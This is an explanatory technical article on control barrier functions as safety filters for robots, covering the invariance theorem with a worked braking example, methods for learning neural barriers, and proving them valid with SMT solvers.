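# Learned and certified control barrier functions as safety filters on physical robots

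## What does a control barrier function guarantee?

A control barrier function (CBF), or barrier for short, is a function h that turns the state of a robot, such as its position and speed, into a single number. The number is positive inside a set of safe states, zero at the edge of the set and negative outside it. Software called a safety filter uses h many times a second to check commands from the robot's main controller before they reach the motors. The controller can be a planning program, a person with a joystick or a neural network. The filter changes a command only if it would let the value of h fall too fast.

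Engineers write h by hand for simple machines. This is hard when a robot has many state variables and limited motors, so researchers now often train a neural network to serve as h. The same theorem provides the guarantee in both cases. If h meets a certain inequality at every safe state, then a robot that starts in the safe set and moves as its model predicts never leaves that set. Most research on learned barriers concerns one of these conditions.

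### State, commands and the safe set

The state x is the list of numbers that, together with the commands, settles how the robot moves next. Take a robot that drives straight at a wall. Two numbers suffice: the distance d to the wall, in metres, and the speed v towards it, in metres per second. The command u is an acceleration, negative for braking, and the motors limit it to the range from −a to a. With a dot for "rate of change", the model is

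ḋ = −v,  v̇ = u.

Work on barriers mostly assumes models of a more general shape,

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) describes how the state drifts when the command is zero, and g(x) how strongly each command pushes on each part of the state. For the robot at the wall, f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1). The allowed commands form a bounded set U, and a good deal of the difficulty in what follows comes from those bounds.

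The failure set holds the states that must never occur. Here these are the states with d < 0, in which the front of the robot would be past the surface of the wall. States outside this set can still be unsafe. For example, a robot 10 cm from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s has not hit the wall yet but will. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025), a study of cars that brake with one side on ice, therefore separates the constraint set, which the designer writes down, from a safe set that limited brakes can keep the vehicle inside.

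A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it for all later time. The aim is to find a function h whose safe set {h ≥ 0} avoids the failure set and can be made forward invariant by some controller.

For the robot at the wall, the stopping distance supplies one. At full braking the robot travels v²/(2a) before it stands still, so let

h = d − v²/(2a).

This is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. At d = 2 m, v = 2 m/s and a = 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 1 m and h = 1. (For a robot that is already backing away, the second term drops out.)

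### The barrier condition

The function h is a valid barrier if some suitable function α exists such that, at every state x in the safe set,

sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The bracket is ḣ, the rate at which h changes, split into two parts. L_f h = ∇h·f is the part due to drift, where ∇h is the gradient, the list of slopes of h along each state variable. L_g h u = ∇h·g u is the part that the command controls. "Sup" means the largest value that any allowed command can reach. The designer chooses α, which must be strictly increasing and equal zero at h = 0; the usual choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The condition therefore requires that, at every safe state, at least one allowed command keeps ḣ ≥ −α(h). This lets h fall quickly far from the edge, but only slowly near it and not at all on it.

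For the robot at the wall, the chain rule gives ḣ = −v − (v/a)u. Under full braking, u = −a, this is zero because the robot's stopping distance shrinks as fast as its distance to the wall. Zero is at least −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0, so the condition holds at every safe state and h is a valid control barrier function. Proving the same for a neural network takes a longer argument.

With α(h) = γh and γ = 1, the inequality at d = 2 and v = 2 becomes −2 − u ≥ −1, so u ≤ −1. The robot must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, which is half its maximum. With γ = 2 it could hold its speed for the moment, and with γ = 0.5 it would have to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. The web tutorial *Control Barrier Functions - A Simple Case Study*, which works through a drone flying near a net, describes γ as the inverse of a time constant and suggests 1 as a starting value. γ sets how abruptly the robot may approach the edge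 of the safe set but, in theory, does not affect whether the robot stays inside.

The inequality keeps the state in the set because h would have to fall through zero for the state to leave, and at h = 0 the inequality requires ḣ ≥ 0, since α(0) = 0. Nagumo proved in 1942 that for a system without commands this edge condition is both necessary and sufficient for invariance, and the modern theorem relies on that result. With α(h) = γh, h also shrinks no faster than e^(−γt). If the planner in the example keeps commanding constant speed, the filter holds ḣ = −h, and h drops from 1 to 0.37 after one second. The robot is then about 0.55 m from the wall and moving at about 0.87 m/s. It keeps slowing as it approaches the wall and never reaches it.

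The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which the standard overview, *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), sets out. The gradient of h must not vanish on the edge of the safe set. For example, if a robot rolls towards a wall at a steady 1 m/s and h = d³, where d is its distance from the wall, then ḣ = −3d² = 0 at the wall. The edge condition holds, but the robot still hits the wall. The controller must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in state changes the command by a proportionately small amount. Otherwise the equation of motion may not have a unique solution. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves this continuity for a filter without limits on the command, but notes that the proof does not extend to one with limits.

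The overview adds that if the condition also holds at states somewhat outside the safe set, then h must rise there, and a robot that a gust or a sensor error has pushed out of the set drifts back in. The braking barrier lacks this property because at h < 0 the robot would need to brake harder than its limit a.

### The filter at each time step

The condition says that a harmless command exists. The filter has to find one, preferably close to what the main controller wanted. It does so by solving a quadratic program (QP), a small optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints:

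minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u in U,
subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

At each step, the software reads the current state x and the requested command u_des. It evaluates h, its gradient and the model at x, solves the QP, and sends the resulting u to the motors. Because x is fixed during the calculation, the constraint is linear in u, which makes the QP fast to solve. With a single barrier and no limits on u, the solution has an explicit formula.

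In the running example, the constraint is u ≤ −1. The filter returns −1 if the planner commands constant speed (u_des = 0) or acceleration, and it leaves a command to brake at 1.5 m/s² unchanged. If h is valid, then at every safe state at least one command satisfies both the constraint and the limits on u, so the QP has a solution.

The overview by Ames and colleagues describes an early hardware trial on a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless its controller balances it. The filter was meant to keep the Segway's tilt within 15 degrees of upright, and the optimisation took 0.4 milliseconds on average on a small onboard computer. When the experimenters asked for a swaying motion that went beyond 15 degrees, the Segway stayed within the limit only with the filter on. When they kicked it, it stayed upright with the filter and fell without it. This is a demonstration on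 one machine, and the theorem doesn't cover the kick or the differences between the real Segway and its equations.

### Why distance alone fails

A beginner would probably choose h = d to keep the robot on this side of the wall. The derivative is then ḣ = −v, which does not contain the command u, so L_g h is zero everywhere. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, points out that a filter cannot enforce the condition at states where L_g h is zero, even with unlimited motors.

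With the same α(h) = h, the condition for h = d is v ≤ d. At 2 m and 2 m/s it holds with equality whatever the command, so the filter would let through full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, at constant speed, the robot is at 1.8 m. The condition now fails for every command, so the QP has no solution, although the robot still has plenty of room to stop. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s, h = d classifies the state as safe because the distance is positive, but full braking from there ends in a collision at about 1.4 m/s. The stopping-distance barrier gives h = −0.5 at the same state.

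Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that many published filters rely on plain distance, h = d, which is valid if the software is assumed to command velocity instead of acceleration. The drone tutorial makes this assumption, and its filter caps the speed towards the net at γ times the remaining distance. An instant change of velocity takes infinite force, so the assumption is reasonable for slow robots but not for fast ones. Other constructions differentiate h a second time so that the command appears. Ames and colleagues warned in 2016 that their construction might no longer be valid once the commands have limits.

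The problem of limits appeared in simulation in their own work on adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but keeps a gap to the car ahead. The first barrier was the gap minus the distance the car travels in 1.8 seconds at its current speed. The car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car doing 10 m/s, with a target speed of 22 m/s. It kept the gap, but its accelerations exceeded typical comfort limits because the calculation did not bound the force at the wheels. A new barrier that accounts for the permitted braking fixed this. Their lane-keeping barrier has the same structure as the braking example, with sideways distance and sideways speed in place of d and v.

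### Candidates, valid barriers and certificates

A function proposed as a barrier is a candidate, and it is valid if the barrier condition holds at every state where the theorem requires it. (Chen and colleagues use "candidate" more narrowly, for a function that already has the right sign on the starting states and the dangerous ones.) In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) give two conditions that a checker must establish for a neural barrier. The function h must be negative at every state outside the region that the designer permits. At every state inside that region, either h must be negative or some allowed command must meet the barrier condition. A candidate that passes at a million sampled states may still be invalid, because failure at a single state is enough to refute it.

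A function can also be valid but of little use. If h is positive only when the robot is parked far from the wall, the filter keeps the robot safe but never lets it move. The best safe set is the largest one that some controller can make invariant. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) describes this maximal safe set with the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, which gives the smallest safety margin the robot will meet from each state if it acts as well as possible. In the wall example, with distance as the margin, this function is the braking barrier d − v²/(2a), which is the smallest distance the robot reaches under full braking.

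For most robots, nobody can write down a formula like this. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit of the standard numerical solution at about four state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. They instead choose a backup manoeuvre, such as "brake fully", simulate it from the current state, and use the smallest margin along the way as h. For the robot at the wall, this again gives the stopping-distance formula. For the Segway, which has three state variables, the engineers computed the safe set on a 75 × 75 × 75 grid and fitted a polynomial to it. Because the fit is approximate, the polynomial was strictly only a candidate at first, much like a trained network.

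Barrier certificates are an older, related idea that is easy to confuse with control barrier functions because the formulas look alike. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) uses them to prove that a given system never reaches an unsafe state, without computing all the states it can reach. The controller is already part of that system, so there is no command left to choose. The certificate is a function B that is positive on the unsafe states, zero or negative on the starting states, and not increasing wherever B = 0. B starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so the system is safe. This sign convention is the reverse of the one for h.

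For the robot at the wall, whether B = v²/(2a) − d is a certificate depends on the controller. If the controller always brakes fully until the robot stops, B stays constant, so it is a certificate for every start with d ≥ v²/(2a). If the controller holds the robot's speed instead, B rises at rate v and certifies nothing. A control barrier function, by contrast, does not depend on the controller. It establishes that a suitable command exists at each safe state, and the filter can enforce such a command on top of any controller.

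In 2007 Wieland and Allgöwer extended certificates to the choice of commands and coined the term "control barrier function". Their condition was in effect ḣ ≥ 0, which never lets h fall. In the braking example, that would force the robot to brake at its full 2 m/s² from two metres out, with a metre to spare. In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, combined a new kind of barrier with a QP. That barrier grew to infinity at the edge of the safe set, which is awkward for real-time software. The 2016 paper therefore also developed the form now in general use, in which h is zero at the edge and may fall at a rate of up to α(h). It also showed that this relaxed condition excludes almost no safe sets. Any closed and bounded set that a controller can keep invariant satisfies it for some α, provided that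 h has a non-zero gradient on the edge.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires the robot to start inside the safe set and sets technical conditions on gradients and continuity. It applies to a physical robot only if five further premises hold.

1. The model is correct. The real robot moves as f and g predict, including the strength of its brakes; one that brakes worse than modelled can leave the safe set with the filter working perfectly.
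2. The software knows the state. The filter evaluates h at the true d and v, not at a camera's estimate of them.
3. Time is continuous. The filter corrects the command at every instant, whereas a computer holds each command until the next step and sends it with some delay.
4. The QP has a solution. One valid barrier ensures this by itself, but several constraints at once can conflict with each other or with the motor limits, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note.
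5. The barrier is valid at every state of the safe set, for the true limits on the commands.

Checking h mathematically can settle the fifth premise and sometimes the fourth. The other three concern the robot, its sensors and its computer, so work on h alone cannot establish them.

The conclusion is also narrow, because invariance means only that the robot stays in the set. A robot that stands in front of the wall forever satisfies it. A filter can even prevent a robot from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows mathematically that systems whose original controller would always have reached the target may, once filtered, come to rest somewhere else, circle endlessly or move away without limit. h can remain positive in all of these cases.

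## How is a barrier learned?

Engineers can write down a candidate barrier even for a robot that has no formula like the stopping distance, but limits on the robot's commands often make that candidate invalid. Researchers therefore train neural networks to replace it.

### Why formulas fail when commands are limited

Control engineers count how often they must differentiate a function before the command appears, and call the count its relative degree. The distance to the wall has relative degree two when the command is an acceleration. The usual recipe for such cases, the high-order barrier, builds a second function from the first:

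h₁ = ḋ + γd = γd − v.

Its derivative, ḣ₁ = −γv − u, contains the command, so a filter can act on it. This works with unlimited brakes, but it fails with γ = 1 and the earlier braking limit of 2 m/s². At 3 m from the wall and 3 m/s, h₁ is zero, and keeping it there takes braking at 3 m/s², which exceeds the limit. At 5 m and 5 m/s, h₁ is again zero, so the state counts as safe, but the robot needs 6.25 m to stop. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin et al., 2023) points out that the only valid choice for this system is γ = 0, which forbids all motion towards the wall. A speed cap of 2 m/s would also repair the candidate here, but such repairs are much harder to find for a machine with a dozen state variables.

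Wang, Cohen and colleagues tried the recipe on a simulated race car in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). The car has five state variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turn rate), and the software commands its accelerations within limits. The high-order barrier's safe set included many states from which the car could not stay on the track. A second classical method, backstepping, first treats speed and turn rate as if the software could set them directly, then subtracts a penalty for the gap between their desired and actual values. It also assumes unlimited commands.

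A numerical solver found the maximal safe set for this car on a grid of about 159 million points. Wang and colleagues say such solvers can handle up to about six state variables on standard hardware; Chen and colleagues gave a limit of four in 2021. A common model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, has 13 state variables.

### Penalising violations at sampled states

The most direct way to train a barrier is to sample states and penalise the network wherever a barrier condition fails. Write h_θ for the network with adjustable parameters θ, and [z]₊ for the larger of z and zero. The loss that So and colleagues describe, with signs changed so that positive h means safe, is

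L(θ) = Σ_unsafe [ε + h_θ(x)]₊ + Σ_all [−ḣ_θ(x, π(x)) − γh_θ(x)]₊ + Σ_safe [−h_θ(x)]₊.

The first sum pushes h below −ε on states labelled unsafe, where ε is a small positive margin. The second covers all sampled states and penalises those where the command from some controller π would let h fall faster than γh. The third pushes h to zero or above on states labelled safe. The software computes ḣ from the robot's model and the network's gradient, and gradient descent adjusts θ until the loss stops falling. Some versions replace π(x) with the best allowed command, which is closer to the definition of a valid barrier.

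The loss includes the third sum because the first two alone can produce a useless barrier. If the second sum covers only states with h ≥ 0, where the theorem requires the condition, a network that outputs −1 everywhere has zero loss (for ε at most 1) and an empty safe set. The minimiser can have a small or empty safe set even when the second sum covers all states, as So and colleagues warn.

But the third sum needs labels, and it is hard to know which states to label "safe". If an engineer labels the wall robot safe at 0.5 m and 2 m/s because it has not hit anything, no valid barrier is consistent with that label, and training produces a compromise that violates the barrier condition somewhere. If the engineer labels only nearly stationary robots safe, the learned barrier may be valid but far too restrictive. The ideal labels would mark exactly the maximal safe set, but anyone who can compute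 that set already has a barrier and doesn't need to train one this way.

Even with better labels, a low loss does not guarantee that the barrier conditions hold everywhere. The loss measures them only at a finite number of states, not at the states in between. It also combines the violations at those samples, so an average violation of 0.000001 over a million samples could come from a single sample that violates the condition by 1. Such a state may be rare among random samples but still matter in use, because a filter intervenes mostly near the edge of the safe set, where the condition is tightest.

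Ruling out violations between samples requires a limit on how fast the condition can change from state to state. If its value changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within δ of a sample, then a margin of Lδ at every sample is enough. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ten values for each of 13 variables make 10¹³ samples. Some methods instead use a solver to search for states that violate the condition, and retrain on them.

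### The value function of a fixed policy

The policy neural control barrier function (PNCBF), a method by So and colleagues, does not use safe labels. It starts from any controller that respects the motor limits and learns how close to failure that controller will bring the robot.

Let c(x) be a constraint function, negative in the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For the robot at the wall, c = d. Fix a policy π, meaning a rule that assigns a command to every state, and let x_t be the state after t seconds under that rule. The policy's value function is the smallest margin on the whole future path:

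V^π(x) = inf over t ≥ 0 of c(x_t).

This function is a barrier, and the argument is short.

1. The present moment, t = 0, is part of the path, so V^π(x) ≤ c(x). Every state with V^π ≥ 0 therefore lies outside the failure set.
2. As the robot follows π, moments pass from its future into its past, and no new ones join. The minimum over fewer moments cannot be smaller, so V^π never falls while the robot follows π.
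3. The barrier condition only limits how fast h may fall. The command π(x) does not let V^π fall at all, so at least one allowed command meets the condition, whatever α the designer picks.

(V^π can have kinks, at which it has no gradient. So and colleagues handle these with a generalised notion of solution.)

The argument holds even if π is a poor policy, but the safe set is then small. For example, suppose the wall robot is 2 m from the wall, approaching at 2 m/s, and can brake at up to 2 m/s². If π brakes fully, V^π is the stopping-distance barrier, with a value of 1. If π brakes at half strength, the robot needs the whole 2 m to stop and V^π is 0. If π holds the speed constant, every state in which the robot approaches the wall has a negative value. The idea is close to the backup manoeuvre of Chen and colleagues, but PNCBF runs the simulation during training, while their filter simulates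 the manoeuvre as the robot runs.

To train the network, the researchers simulate π from many starting states for a time T and record the smallest c on each path and the state x_T at its end. They then minimise

[V_θ(x₀) − min{ min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of c(x_t), V_θ(x_T) }]².

The network's estimate at x_T replaces the unsimulated future, which makes long simulations unnecessary but admits false solutions. If V_θ equals −100 everywhere, and c never drops that low, both terms of the difference are −100 and the loss is zero. Discounting prevents this by mixing the values of c along the path into the target, so a constant V_θ no longer gives zero loss. A discounted value function does not satisfy the barrier condition, so the researchers reduce the discount to zero during training.

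Because a filter built on V^π keeps at least as large a set invariant as π did, So and colleagues treat the filtered controller as a new policy and train again. They have no proof that the safe set keeps growing, but on a system with the same dynamics as the wall robot, it almost covered the true maximal set after two rounds. In a harder simulation, two quadcopters had to stay within radio range of each other and avoid a faster obstacle. The starting policy flew them in a circle and ignored both requirements. After two rounds, the share of starting states that led to a violation was close to zero, 90% below the next best method. The researchers also trained a barrier for a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, and flew the filter on two real drones.

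The theorem applies to the exact V^π, but the network only approximates it. According to So and colleagues, the method has no safety guarantee without a separate check of the barrier condition. The simulated paths also depend on an accurate model.

### Approximating the Hamilton-Jacobi value function

If π is the best possible policy, V^π becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V, and its safe set is the maximal one. Nobody has the best policy in advance, but V satisfies an equation that does not mention a policy:

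min{ c(x) − V(x), max over u in U of ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) } = 0.

This is a variational inequality. At every state, both quantities in the braces are at least zero, and one of them is zero. If the first is zero, the present is the most dangerous moment the robot will face, as when it is backing away from the wall. If the second is zero, the most dangerous moment is still to come, and the best command can only just keep V from falling. The robot approaching the wall is in this situation, because full braking holds d − v²/(2a) constant.

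V meets the barrier condition for the same reason V^π does. The filter still lets V fall at the usual limited rate, because a controller that never let it fall would be too restrictive, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes.

Safety requires only the inequalities, which are that V ≤ c and that some command keeps V from falling. The equality also makes the safe set as large as possible. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) therefore trains a network to satisfy the inequalities. If they hold, the QP always has a solution on the learned safe set, but the evidence that they hold is empirical.

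A network can be trained to satisfy the equation without labels or simulated paths, by sampling states, evaluating the left-hand side for the network and minimising its square. In *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024) train barriers this way for a double integrator (a point with a commanded acceleration) and a seven-variable aircraft model. They add a separate penalty for violations of the barrier condition.

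Without further measures, this loss also has false solutions. Suppose V is a constant that lies below c at every state. Its gradient is zero, so the second quantity is zero, the first is positive, and the equation holds everywhere. Since c is negative in the failure set, the constant must also be negative, so the safe set is empty. Manda and colleagues use a discounted version, which adds γV to the second quantity. This excludes negative constants, although V = 0 still solves the equation wherever c ≥ 0.

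### Labels from extreme commands

VertexCBF, which Derajić and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the equation and adds a modest number of states with approximately known values. It computes these values efficiently by using the fact that, in models of the standard form f(x) + g(x)u, the term that the command controls, ∇V·g u, is linear in u. A linear function on a box, or on any convex shape with flat sides, reaches its maximum at a corner. For the wall robot the corners are full braking and full acceleration, while a robot with six independently limited commands has 64 corners.

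The program labels each sampled state with a tree search. It applies each corner command for a short time step, then each corner command again from every resulting state, and so on for K steps. Each path's score is the smallest value of c along it, and the highest score becomes the label. With 64 corners and 40 steps, the full tree has 64⁴⁰ paths, so the program keeps only the best few hundred partial paths at each step. Dropping paths can only lower a label, which makes it more conservative. If K is too small, the label can be too high, because the search misses collisions just after the last step.

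In tests on a simulated underwater vehicle, the time step affected the learned safe set. With 40 steps of 0.02 seconds, the search covered 0.8 seconds, less than the vehicle needs to brake, and 3.9% of the states that the trained network classed as safe were unsafe. With steps between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, that share was at most 1.2%. With steps of 0.4 seconds, the simulation became inaccurate and the learned safe set shrank.

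The training loss is a weighted sum of the squared equation error on many unlabelled states and the squared error against the labels. On 15 simulated systems, the researchers compared this method with one that used only the equation and another that took its labels from a planner that samples commands at random from the full allowed range. For seven of the systems, the table gives the false-safe rate, which is the percentage of states classed as safe from which the simulated robot broke the constraint. "Empty" means that no training run found any safe states.

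| System (state variables, commands) | Equation only | Equation and random-search labels | VertexCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2, 1) | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cart-pole (4, 1) | 88.1 | empty | 0.16 |
| 3D double integrator (6, 3) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landing rocket (7, 2) | 76.5 | 56.4 | 1.17 |
| Quadruped trunk (9, 4) | 99.98 | empty | 0.07 |
| Underwater vehicle (12, 6) | 22.2 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
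| Quadrotor (13, 4) | 5.75 | 1.21 | 1.07 |

VertexCBF stayed below 1.2% on all 15 systems. It also had, or tied for, the largest volume of correctly identified safe states on every system. Seven of the systems have at most four state variables, so a grid solver could compute their true safe sets. On those seven, the overlap between the learned and true sets was 93% to 99.8% of their union. The random-search labels produced no false-safe errors on the pendulum, but the overlap was only 34%.

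The labels seem to matter more than the equation. On the pendulum, training worked about equally well for every weight on the equation from 0 (labels alone) to 0.5. At 0.7 the safe set was empty in every run, and at 0.9 every state classed as safe was unsafe. The equation-only baseline is weaker evidence against Manda and colleagues' method than it looks, because it lacks their discount and their separate penalty for violations.

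The false-safe rates are estimates from simulated runs of limited length, on the same model as in training. The simulated robot also followed the most cautious command at every step, but a filter does not do this when a planner keeps commanding motion towards the obstacle. Derajić and colleagues state that they have no formal error bound. They have also used one of these barriers, with a margin for model error, on a real robot among pedestrians.

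### The residual form

Both Manda and colleagues and VertexCBF build part of the safety requirement into the network's structure. The exact value function never exceeds c, so they write the barrier as

h(x) = c(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0,

and train a network to represent only the correction r. Its last layer is a softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ) up to scaling, which is smooth and always positive. The designer supplies c, usually a distance to the nearest obstacle, and r accounts for speed, heading and limited motors. For the approaching wall robot the ideal correction is the stopping distance, v²/(2a).

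If h ≥ 0, then c ≥ r ≥ 0, so the learned safe set cannot overlap the failure set, even if training went badly. Derajić's dissertation on this line of work, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), restricts this claim to obstacles that c represents. A pedestrian the sensors have missed does not appear in c.

The form does not guarantee invariance. If r is close to zero everywhere, h is almost the plain distance d, which is not a valid barrier for the robot at the wall. The structure excludes states in which the robot has already collided, but excluding those in which a collision has become unavoidable requires an accurate r, which the structure does not ensure. The dissertation therefore calls the learned functions "barrier candidates".

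The residual form makes training more reliable. To produce a constant h, the network would have to learn r = c − a, which is harder than learning a constant. When VertexCBF replaced the residual form with an ordinary network, equation-only training collapsed to an empty safe set on 14 of the 15 systems. With the tree-search labels, the false-safe rate rose on 13 of the 15, for example from 0.16% to 20% on the cart-pole and from 1.1% to 6% on the quadrotor.

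### One barrier per obstacle

A barrier is harder to learn for a robot in a crowd, because the positions and speeds of 15 pedestrians add dozens of state variables and the number of pedestrians keeps changing. *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, March 2026) learns a barrier for one robot and one pedestrian and reuses it for every pedestrian in view.

The state of a wheeled robot and a pedestrian has four variables: the pedestrian's relative position (two numbers), relative heading and speed. The failure set is fixed in these coordinates, because a collision always means that the distance between the two is at most the sum of their radii. Four variables are few enough for a grid solver, which computes the value function assuming that the pedestrian turns in the worst possible way, at up to 0.35 radians per second. The solver took about 10 seconds, and training a network in residual form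 on the result took five and a half minutes. The network has 4,837 parameters and replaces a table of 1.28 million values. An earlier method by the same group, which learned one value function for several obstacles together, needed about 35 hours.

While the robot drives, the software evaluates the network once for each pedestrian and combines the results h₁, …, h_M with a smooth minimum:

h = −(1/β) ln( e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M) ).

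The gradient of the ordinary minimum jumps wherever a different pedestrian becomes the most dangerous. The smooth version has a gradient everywhere and never exceeds the smallest hᵢ, so it is conservative. It becomes more conservative as the number of pedestrians grows. At β = 4, the value used in the experiments, two pedestrians with hᵢ = 1 give a combined value of 0.83, and ten give 0.42.

Even if every pairwise barrier is valid, the combination may not be. When two pedestrians approach from opposite sides, the robot may be able to dodge either one but not both, and it cannot stop because its minimum speed in this model is 0.25 m/s. The combined barrier's value also jumps whenever a new pedestrian comes into view. Derajić and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios for each crowd size, with pedestrians who did not try to avoid the robot. The success rate, the share of runs that reached the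 goal without a collision, was up to 18% higher than with the strongest competing method. It fell as the crowd grew, and Derajić and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the gap between the combined barrier and the true value function for the whole crowd. They also tried the method on a real ground robot and a small drone.

### Learning from recorded data

The methods so far need a model that researchers can simulate or differentiate. Where no model exists, *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) learns the Hamilton-Jacobi value and its derivatives from the system's observed behaviour. Such learning usually involves some failures, which may be acceptable in simulation but not on an expensive robot. Other researchers therefore learn from recordings.

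In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) assume known dynamics and a set of safe trajectories from an expert, such as a human driver. They find h by optimisation and prove it safe using limits on how fast the functions involved can change, much like the margin Lδ above. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) object that such proofs assume recordings dense enough to cover every region where the robot will operate. Because labels can also be scarce, *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) combines labelled and unlabelled trajectories.

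Thin coverage is a particular problem for a filter because each correction moves the robot off the recorded paths, into states where training did not constrain h. If the network outputs a high value there, the filter will let the robot go further in that direction. The usual remedy is to run the new filter, record the states the robot reaches, and retrain, but this means running an unproven filter on the robot.

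Tabbara and Sibai instead lower h away from the data. At each safe recorded state, their program samples random commands and uses a learned model of the motion to predict the state that follows each one. A penalty pushes down a smooth maximum of h over these predicted states. Other loss terms hold h up at the recorded states, so unfamiliar states get lower values and the filter steers away from them.

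Tabbara and Sibai tested this in four simulated environments. In the simplest, where a point had to get around a circle, the ordinary neural barrier prevented all collisions and the extra penalty changed little. When the robot had only overhead camera images, a controller trained to imitate the recordings collided in 36% of runs without a filter, 6% with the ordinary barrier and none with the conservative one. It reached the goal in 98% of runs without a filter, 68% with the ordinary barrier and 86% with the conservative barrier. In a swimming task with a speed limit, the ordinary barrier raised the average cost of violations over five controllers from 1.49 without a filter to 2.34, while the conservative barrier reduced it to 0.59. The method has no formal guarantee, its penalty needs tuning for each task, and Tabbara and Sibai have not tried it on a physical robot.

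## How do SMT solvers and exact methods prove a neural barrier valid?

A trained candidate may violate the barrier conditions at states that nobody sampled, so proving it valid requires a method that covers every state. The most general method is to write the barrier conditions as a logical formula and check it with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. For ReLU networks, exact methods can also divide the state space into regions where the network is linear and check the regions at the boundary of the safe set.

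### Searching for a violation

An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true. Validity is a claim about every state, so the formula expresses the opposite, namely that some state x breaks a condition:

x is in the failure set and h(x) ≥ 0, or
h(x) = 0 and max over u in U of ḣ(x, u) < 0.

If the solver proves that no x satisfies this formula, the candidate is valid. If it finds one, that state is a counterexample. (The second line covers only the edge of the safe set, which is enough under the conditions of the 2016 result by Ames and colleagues.)

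Take a point on a line that moves according to ẋ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5. It drifts away from zero, faster the further out it is, and the motor can push back with at most 0.5. The point must stay within |x| ≤ 1, so the obvious candidate is h = 1 − x². Its rate of change is ḣ = −2x(x + u). The best command pushes towards zero at full strength, which gives

max ḣ = |x| − 2x².

The solver therefore looks for an x with 1 − x² = 0 and |x| − 2x² < 0. It finds x = 1, where the second expression equals −1. The drift there is 1 and the motor can cancel only half of it, so the point leaves the permitted range whatever the filter does.

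For h = 0.25 − x², the rate of change is the same, but the edge lies at x = ±0.5. There |x| − 2x² is exactly zero, not negative, so the second line has no solution. The first line has none either, because every state with h ≥ 0 is well inside the permitted range. The candidate is therefore valid. No valid barrier for this system has a larger safe set, because the drift is stronger than the motor when |x| > 0.5.

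The "max over u" was easy to remove here because ḣ is linear in u, so the best command is always at one end of the allowed interval. Many tools instead fix a controller in advance, which makes the command a known function of the state. The solver then checks a barrier certificate rather than a control barrier function.

### What Z3 and dReal can decide

Work on neural barriers mostly uses two solvers, one of which is Z3. Z3 handles formulas made of polynomials, and its answers are exact both when it finds a solution and when it proves that none exists. It can do this by dividing the state space into cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. Z3 cannot handle sines, exponentials or tanh, a common activation function (the function each neuron applies to its input). This excludes many robots, since even a simple car model contains the sine and cosine of the heading.

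dReal accepts such functions. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, illustrate the kind of question it can settle with a network of two tanh neurons:

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2.

A solver that supports tanh can prove that g is never negative for x ≥ 0. The same kind of reasoning applies to h and ḣ, although the formulas are much longer.

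dReal is only "δ-complete". It gives one of two answers. "Unsat" proves that the formula has no solution. "δ-sat" means that a loosened formula, in which each equation and inequality may be off by a small amount δ, has a solution. The original formula may still have none, so the counterexample can be spurious.

A barrier needs some slack to pass dReal, which can report a false counterexample even for the valid barrier h = 0.25 − x². At x = 0.5 the best ḣ is exactly zero, so the state satisfies "ḣ < 0" once the inequality is loosened at all. Z3 would not report this false counterexample. With h = 0.24 − x², the best ḣ on the edge is about 0.01, much larger than a δ of one millionth, so dReal can prove this slightly smaller set safe.

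### Training against the solver

A counterexample is also useful as training data. In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a learner trains a network on a finite set of states, and a verifier then searches the whole state space for violations. The learner adds any violations to the training set and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists or when time runs out. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how the network was trained, only on the verifier's final check.

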